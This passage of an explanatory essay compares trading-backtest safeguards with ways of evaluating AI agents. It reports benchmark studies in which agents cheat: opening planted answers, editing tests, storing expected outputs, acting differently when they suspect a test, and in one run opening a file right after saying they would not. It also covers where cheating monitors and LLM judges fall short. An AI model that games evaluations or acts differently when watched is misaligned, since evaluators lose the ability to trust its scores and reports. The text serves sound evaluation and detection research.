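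The figure of one half may include harmless mistakes, because the study counted any edit to the evaluation script as an attempt, and the two language models, TinyLlama and Qwen1.5-7B, are small and old enough to make clumsy edits. But harmless edits would not explain why many reported scores were well above the true ones. The figure may also reflect the mix of agent designs rather than a typical agent. The study ran two designs equally often and found the same rate of 0.5 for both language models, so one design may have edited the script nearly every time and the other almost never.

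### How cheating varies by model and task

An error in a fill model helps every trading rule that happens to trigger it. In a sandbox, the gain also depends on whether the agent is inclined to exploit the flaw. *CHEATBENCH* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares this inclination across nine agents and ten kinds of task. A typical task makes clear that the user expects independent work, and contains a clue that leads to the answer. An agent counts as cheating if it opens the answer, but not if it only finds the clue.

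The table shows six of the agents. Cheating meant opening a planted proof in the mathematics tasks, consulting a chess or Go program in the games, and searching for the existing fix in the software tasks. The overall figure is the average of all ten categories.

| Agent | Mathematical research | Board games | Software engineering | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% | 0% | 0% | 11% |
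| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92% | 2% | 10% | 46% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90% | 25% | 0% | 47% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 95% | 82% | 0% | 72% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 0% | 68% | 75% |
| Grok 4.7 | 98% | 100% | 15% | 78% |

An agent's cheating rate varies by category. GPT-6 Sol never searched for the known fix but cheated in most other categories, while DeepSeek V4 Pro often searched for the fix and never consulted a game program. Knowing that an agent didn't cheat on coding tasks is therefore little help in predicting how it will behave in mathematics.

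The harness and the wording of the prompt also affect how often models cheat. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated 42% of the time in its developer's harness and 97% in a general one. Adding "Don't cheat!" to the prompt lowered GPT-6 Astra's overall score from 47% to 3%, but Gemini 3.8 Flash's only from 75% to 59%. In a separate chess test, the original prompt asked agents to beat the best algorithms, which they could not do honestly. When Phan and colleagues instead asked them to show their ability against "other players", GPT-6 Astra cheated in 15% of games, down from 90%.

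Several CheatBench tasks are also impossible to complete honestly. The checker for protein designs accepts only planted sequences, and the one for jigsaw puzzles rejects the correct number of pieces. The agents don't know this and see only their honest attempts failing. The cheating rates therefore measure behavior after repeated failure and probably overstate cheating on ordinary tasks. They could also miss some cheating, because an agent may ignore a planted opportunity and cheat in another way.

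### Agents that suspect a test

A trading rule runs the same way in a backtest and a live market unless its author programmed it to distinguish them. But a language model can infer from the prompt or the files that it may be in a test. In October 2025, the news article *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Anthropic's newest Claude model detected when it was being evaluated.

If a model recognizes that it is being tested and behaves differently, even a simulator with perfectly accurate physics or prices will give the wrong score. More tests of the same kind won't help, because the model can recognize those too.

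There is some experimental evidence that models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, describes what happened when researchers edited a model's written reasoning. Its covert behavior increased when they removed passages in which it considered that it was in a test, and decreased when they inserted such passages. A model that recognizes a safety test would then look better in the test than it is in ordinary use.

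CheatBench found no such improvement. Agents cheated in 74.6% of the runs where they said they suspected a test of their honesty, and in 62.3% of the others. This does not show that suspicion encourages cheating, because an agent that suspects a shortcut is bait has usually found it, and agents that never found it had less chance to cheat. The two results also measure different things, since the talk describes changes to the reasoning, while CheatBench only sorted finished runs.

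An agent's stated intentions can be a poor guide to its actions. In one CheatBench run, Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein as a test of its own ability. After seven rejected designs, it wrote that it should not look at a colleague's work, and its next action was to open the file.

### The verdict from real use

Traders eventually learn whether a strategy makes money, but many AI tasks never have such a clear outcome. A user who asks an agent to fix a bug may never run the case that still fails, and a reader of a long research report may not notice an invented result.

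Real profit, however, is a slow and noisy measure, and it can take a decade to confirm that even a good strategy works. A company whose agent handles thousands of requests a day could measure its real success rate within days, if it could reliably tell which requests the agent had resolved. The mismatch between τ-bench's reward and its human customers' judgments suggests that this is often the hard part. Failures are easier to measure for robots than for trading strategies or these agents, because a fall on a real floor is quick and obvious.

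### The people around a backtest

It may be fairer to compare an agent with a whole trading firm than with a trading rule. People at the firm write the rule, choose the data and report the result, and they often profit from a good result. The firm has the awareness and the ability to tamper that the rule lacks.

The cases support much of this reply, since both tampering and awareness of a test already occur in finance. F-Squared's chief executive kept advertising a false record after his analyst reported the error. Quantopian's coin-flip entrants knew when the backtest would end, so they wrote programs that behaved differently during it.

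In trading, though, tampering with results is not part of the search, so a program that tries 55,000 settings does not get better at misleading its owner. Reinforcement learning can make a model more likely to tamper if a tampered score is rewarded, and the model may keep tampering in later tasks. An agent can also repeat a trick in thousands of runs without anyone deciding to commit fraud. The law gives people a reason not to commit fraud, as F-Squared's settlement shows, but it does not deter an agent in the middle of a run in the same way.

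Some people at AI developers also gain from a high score. The best of Meta's private leaderboard variants could look too good without any agent tampering. A published AI score can therefore contain both errors that an agent exploited and errors that its developers had little reason to look for.

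## Which trading safeguards carry over to AI

*A Backtesting Protocol in the Era of Machine Learning* (Arnott, Harvey and Markowitz, 2019) offers a checklist for testing trading strategies. It opens with a strategy that buys shares whose ticker symbol has S as its third letter and bets against those whose third letter is U. On New York Stock Exchange shares, the strategy made a good profit from 1963 to 1988 and did even better from 1989 to 2015. It seldom traded, so trading costs would have been negligible. It was just the luckiest of thousands of letter combinations, yet it would have passed a holdout test on the second half of the data.

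Their checklist covers seven areas, from writing down why a strategy should work before testing it to rewarding researchers for sound work instead of good results. The table lists ten safeguards from this checklist and the trading cases above, with a verdict on each.

| Trading practice | AI form | What it cannot detect | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove future information by design | Sandboxes without later code or open internet access | Answers the model has memorized | Carries over |
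| Log every trial | A log that the harness writes | Fixed flaws; trials by other people | Carries over |
| Use a holdout once | Hidden tests that differ in kind from the visible ones | Flaws that both sets of tests share | Carries over with changes |
| Run a placebo test on data with no signal | Tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating | Which passes on ordinary tasks are false | Carries over with changes |
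| Plant a leak to check the detector | Cheating inserted into recorded runs | Kinds of cheating that nobody planted | Carries over |
| Audit trade by trade | Reading code, transcripts and system records | Subtle cases; anything the records omit | Carries over with changes |
| Distrust implausibly high scores | A ceiling on honest scores | Modest false gains | Fails, unless the ceiling is known |
| Rerun in a second engine | A second harness, grader or simulator | Flaws in shared data or tests | Carries over with changes |
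| Add noise and pessimistic costs | Varied simulators and simulated users | Errors common to every version | Carries over with changes |
| Trade a small amount first | A limited release | Rare failures | Carries over with changes; fails if one failure is severe |

### Closing leaks and counting trials

Evidence from AI strongly supports removing future information. Scores fell when Cursor's strict harness hid the known fixes, and Gençay's trading agent could not select a feature that used later data. Developers can also look for leaks before they run an agent. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that reads a task's files and settings and traces how protected information, or the agent's own edits, could reach the score. From the task files alone, the program found between 77% and 100% of the exploit chains that human reviewers had already identified in recorded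 runs on three benchmarks.

Each way an agent can cheat needs its own barrier. In one of the recorded runs, an agent had to work out which telecom records belonged together. It could not tamper with the grader, which ran in a separate environment, but it downloaded the answers from a public copy of the task.

Logging every trial is easier in AI than in trading, because the harness can do it automatically. The log also has to cover choices the researcher could have made but didn't. Arnott and colleagues give the example of a researcher who has 20 variables and tests the products of only two pairs. The count should include all 190 possible pairs, since a different two might have looked promising.

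An agent's own log of its experiments is a poor substitute for one kept by the harness. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents small data-modeling tasks and told them to record every experiment. Kimi K2.5 recorded none in 99 of 178 runs. It may have run no experiments or failed to write them down, and a harness log would show which.

### Why hidden tests added little in EvilGenie

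*EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) measured how well held-out tests detect cheating by coding agents on 154 hard problems from programming contests. The agents could read and edit most of each problem's tests, but the researchers held back a random 30%, up to a maximum of ten tests. They treated a program as suspect if it passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one.

Three commercial agents produced 14 such programs. Seven involved cheating, such as storing the expected answers, and three used a heuristic, a shortcut that gives the right answer only for some inputs. The other four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or overlooked a special case. Three other heuristic programs passed every visible and hidden test.

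The holdout missed these three because it came from the same pool as the visible tests. One heuristic program in the study checked every possibility for small inputs and printed 0 for large ones. If the correct answer is 0 for nearly all the large inputs in the pool, a random sample of the pool will rarely expose the shortcut. In the notation of the first section, a holdout like this replaces the chance error εᵢ but keeps the fixed error bᵢ.

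A language model acting as judge did better because it read the program and saw that the code printed 0 without solving anything. GPT-5 judged 308 submissions, 12 of which human reviewers had classed as cheating. On clear problems, it wrongly flagged one submission as cheating and missed no known cases. It missed two cases on faulty problems, where a test contradicted the problem's description. GPT-5 hadn't seen the tests, so a program deliberately written to match a wrong test looked like an honest mistake.

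The result may overstate how well the judge detects cheating. The reviewers examined only the programs that at least one detector had flagged, plus a few others, so cheating that escaped every detector would not count as a miss. Contest programs are also short, and the judge gets a complete description of what they should do.

A holdout works better if its tests differ in kind from the visible ones. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) has 30 large programming tasks, with visible tests that check single features and hidden tests that combine them. For a database, the visible tests check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test may require both together. The task description asks for the combinations, so a correct program passes both sets.

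In one search, an agent wrote a real compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. The compiler passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. But the search eventually selected a 2,900-line table of stored outputs, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

A gap between visible and hidden test scores doesn't prove cheating. Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the features worked separately but not together, as in a database program that passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. Making tests of combined features visible reduced the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9, but widened it by 25 points on the compiler task.

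### Tasks with no honest way to pass

A trader can test a strategy search by running it on random prices, where any profit must come from luck or a faulty backtest. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built an equivalent for coding agents by changing tests in two existing benchmarks to contradict the task descriptions. A test might require a function to return 5 when the description implies 4. The agents had instructions to follow the description, so any pass meant the agent had disobeyed those instructions.

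A placebo test is useful only if honest work can't pass it. For SWE-bench tasks, the researchers therefore scored the original correct fix and an empty one, and dropped any task that either passed. In the version with one changed value per task, this removed 8.8% of the altered tests.

As in CheatBench, the results depended on the task and the prompt. GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks altered by one value, but only 2.9% of the equivalent contest problems. On contest problems with two contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with a loose prompt and 1% of the time when told to stop and report faulty tests.

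The rate does not show which of an agent's ordinary passes are false, and like CheatBench's rates, it may overstate cheating on ordinary tasks. Gabor and colleagues add that many of the supposed cheats were corrections of wrong tests, which a user might welcome if the instructions didn't forbid them.

BaitBench contains a placebo closer to the random prices. The labels in one of its three tasks are coin flips, so no model can be expected to exceed 50% accuracy on new data without cheating. Two language models classified 16.3% of the runs on this task as cheating.

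The other two tasks have an honest solution and an optional shortcut. In one of them, every row of data belongs to an entity, such as a customer or a device, and the number to predict is

y = β·x + bₑ + noise

where x is a list of 50 measurements, β·x is the part a model can learn from them, and bₑ is a fixed amount for entity e that has nothing to do with the measurements. The same entities appear in the training data and the public test data, so an agent can work out bₑ from earlier rows. This fails on the hidden test data, where every entity is new. The judges found cheating in 82.5% of runs on this task.

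Whether the shortcut is cheating depends on what the model is for. For example, a shop predicting what its existing customers will spend should use each customer's history. The basic instructions asked for the best public score and did not say that the entities would change. Half of the runs included a warning against such shortcuts. Across all three tasks, the judges found cheating in 54.0% of runs with the warning and 60.2% of runs without it. The 54.0% is better evidence of misbehavior because those agents had been warned. Asking agents to assess the validity of each experiment as they logged it made no clear difference either.

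### Checking the detector

Planting a known leak shows what a detector misses, as when Gençay's planted strategy passed deflation. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) used this method to test language models that review the work of AI research agents. They inserted cheating into 128 records of real research runs, changed the later outputs to match, and added 41 records in which an agent had cheated on its own.

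The reviewing models had to identify which commands in each record were part of the cheating. The median record had 264 commands and more than a million characters, and only one of its commands was part of the cheating. The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5, reached an F1 score of 65 out of 100, which is high only when a reviewer finds most of the cheating commands and flags few others. Every record contained cheating, so the test does not measure how often a reviewer would accuse an honest agent.

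*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) tested how well four language models detected cheating in 1,577 coding runs. They caught between 67% and 87% of the cheating and wrongly flagged between 4% and 11% of the honest runs. Even the lower false-alarm rates are a problem when cheating is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs involve cheating. A model that catches 87% of them and flags 4.7% of the honest runs, as Kimi K2.5 did, would flag 87 cheating runs and about 465 honest ones, so about five in six flagged runs would be honest.

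Those error rates may be optimistic, because the researchers used the same runs to choose the judges' prompts and thresholds. A judge needs its own holdout, a set of runs that played no part in tuning it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge tuned on 15 software projects until it agreed with human labels on 80% of them. On the full set of 54 projects, agreement was 51.9%. If the full set included the original 15, the judge agreed on only about 41% of the rest.

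### Reading the work itself

A trader can audit a backtest by checking whether each order would have filled at the recorded price. The AI equivalent is to read an agent's code and the record of what it did, which becomes harder as tasks grow. In ImpossibleBench, language models caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on contest problems but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench tasks, which involve many files.

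The judges sometimes accepted an agent's plausible explanation for code that contradicted the task. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) found a similar weakness in its judges, which relied too much on the agent's own account and often excused empty or trivial solutions as poor engineering. When these judges were correct, they usually quoted specific lines of code, so a developer could require them to do so for every verdict, including those that clear the agent.

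A transcript also leaves out events the agent doesn't see, such as which files the grader received and where the final score came from. Zheng and colleagues tested how well detectors could tell whether an agent had actually used an exploit. A detector that read only transcripts was right 36% of the time, compared with 96% for their own system, which also used records from the surrounding software. They tested it on their own collection of runs, so it may be less accurate elsewhere.

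Good records don't replace judgment about the task. In the telecom case, the submitted file had the right format and the right answers, and it reached the grader by the permitted route, so a reviewer had to recognize that the downloaded files were the answer key.

### When is a score too good?

Investors distrust very high Sharpe ratios. *Backtesting* (Harvey and Liu, 2015) describes a common practice of cutting the ratio from a backtest in half. Unlike deflation, this cut does not depend on the number of trials.

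The range of plausible scores is less stable in AI than in trading. Honest scores can rise quickly from one model to the next, so a limit based on last year's models would reject real progress. A score limit helps only where the task itself sets one, as with BaitBench's coin flips. One faulty problem in EvilGenie asks for any pair of numbers that meets a condition, but for one input its test accepts only 20250126 and 1 out of countless correct pairs. An agent that gives this pair without access to the test has almost certainly seen the answer. A modest leak would stay below any score limit.

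### Five engines, one strategy

Yin, Miki and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting*, ran 15 strategies through five backtesting programs, using the same stated trading costs and the same prices for 180 large US companies from 2020 to 2024. One strategy had no trading costs, and all five programs gave exactly the same result for it. With costs, the programs' total returns differed by less than 0.75% for most strategies. The largest difference, 3.71%, came from a strategy that replaced its whole portfolio every month at double the normal cost. No strategy had a positive Sharpe ratio in one program and a negative one in another.

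Yin and colleagues found larger errors while preparing the comparison. By default, the program Backtrader divided the commission rate by 100, so a cost of 0.18% became 0.0018%. Its results looked plausible until they were compared with those of the other programs. Another program, NautilusTrader, stopped after 62 of 1,258 trading days without an error message. The researchers corrected Backtrader and excluded NautilusTrader. They recommend checking a backtest in at least two other programs, because different pairs of programs produce conflicting results for different strategies.

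Agreement among engines is not evidence that their shared data is sound. All 180 companies had complete price histories for the period, so all five programs would have missed survivorship bias in the same way. For the same reason, running a coding agent's tests in a second harness does not correct a faulty test. When Prasad and colleagues moved two of their agents to a different harness, the cheating rates did not change significantly, as expected if the shortcut is in the data. A better check for coding is a second set of tests written by people who have not seen the first.

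### Noise and pessimistic assumptions

A careful trader assumes higher costs than expected and checks whether the profit survives.

Adding noise carries over best to physics simulators and world models, where the right amount helped controllers transfer to the real setting. In a coding sandbox, changing a program's inputs can expose stored answers, but it won't stop an agent that can look up the new answers. The nearest equivalent of assuming pessimistic trading costs is to count doubtful cases, such as timeouts, as failures.

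Stricter conditions can also hurt honest work. Hiding the tests in ImpossibleBench reduced successful cheating almost to zero but lowered scores on the ordinary tasks. Letting agents read but not edit the tests restored those scores, but stopped only the cheating that relied on edits.

### A small live trial

Arnott and colleagues consider live trading the only true out-of-sample test, because researchers already know roughly what happened in the years they hold back. A small live trial also limits the damage, since a trader who buys $10,000 of shares without borrowing can't lose more than that.

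A small trial of an AI agent has no such limit, because an agent with permission to delete a company's database could do so on its first task. A small trial can also miss rare failures. If an agent fails with probability p on each task, it completes n tasks without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 5% when p is about 3/n. After 1,000 tasks without a failure, the true rate could still be 0.3%, or about 300 failures in the next 100,000 tasks. That rate may be acceptable for misfiled emails but not for deleted databases.

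When a single failure would be severe, developers can restrict the agent to actions they can undo, or have a person approve each action. Requiring approval makes the trial safer but less informative, because nobody sees what a rejected action would have done.

### Diagnosing a jump from 60% to 90%

Suppose a developer tries 200 versions of a coding agent, scores each by the share of the same 500 old bugs it fixes, and keeps the best. The first version scores 60% and the best scores 90%. The gain could come from luck, a leak, a scoring flaw or real improvement. The developer saves both versions, their fixes and the log, then runs five checks. The table shows the expected result of each check if the gain had only one cause.

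| Check, in order | Luck | Leak | Scoring flaw | Real improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare the gain with the luck expected from 200 trials | Within the expected range | Usually larger | Usually larger | Usually larger |
| 2. Score the saved fixes, and an empty one, with a clean copy of the tests | No change | No change | Score falls, or the empty fix passes | No change |
| 3. Rerun both versions with and without access to published fixes | Access makes no difference | Gain shrinks without access | Access makes no difference | Access makes little difference |
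| 4. Read a sample of passes and the system's records | Ordinary fixes | Copied fixes | Wrong fixes that pass | Correct fixes |
| 5. Score both versions once on new bugs, with tests by other people | Gain disappears | Gain disappears, if the new fixes are not available | Gain disappears, if the new tests lack the flaw | Gain remains |

The first check needs only arithmetic. At 60% accuracy on 500 bugs, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points. The best of 200 equally good, independent versions would score about 6 points too high (2.8 standard errors), so ordinary luck can't explain a 30-point gain. With only 20 bugs it could, because in about half of such searches at least one of the 200 versions would fix 18 or more, a score of at least 90%. This assumes that no version has stored answers or combined many chance patterns, as in the random-label experiment of Dwork and colleagues.

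The second check takes minutes because the agent doesn't have to run again. It detects altered tests and a grader that accepts anything, but not tests that are too weak. The third check takes longer. It needs both versions because blocking access may also remove legitimate help that was available in the old version.

In the fourth check, the reviewer looks for weak tests and unexpected ways to get the answers, using the log to decide where to start. If the score rose by 20 points in one trial, the reviewer first looks at what changed in that version. A sudden rise could also come from fixing a real fault, so it doesn't prove an exploit by itself.

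The new bugs are used last because each use makes them less reliable as a holdout. They should come from private projects or have been fixed after the model's training ended. If the same people write the new tests from the same template as the old ones, this check may repeat the original flaw.

Several causes may each contribute to the gain. Suppose the new version scores 90% and the old one 60%, a gain of 30 points. With clean tests, the scores are 86% and 60%, and the gain is 26 points. Without access to published fixes, the scores are 72% and 57%, and the gain falls to 15 points. On 500 new bugs, the scores are 68% and 56%, and the gain falls to 12 points.

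In this example, the new version's advantage falls from 30 points to roughly 12. Altered tests account for about 4 points of the drop and published fixes for about 11. The other 3 could be luck in the original search or in the new test, where the difference between the versions has a standard error of about 3 points. The new version is still better and could go on to a limited trial on code where the developer can undo its changes.
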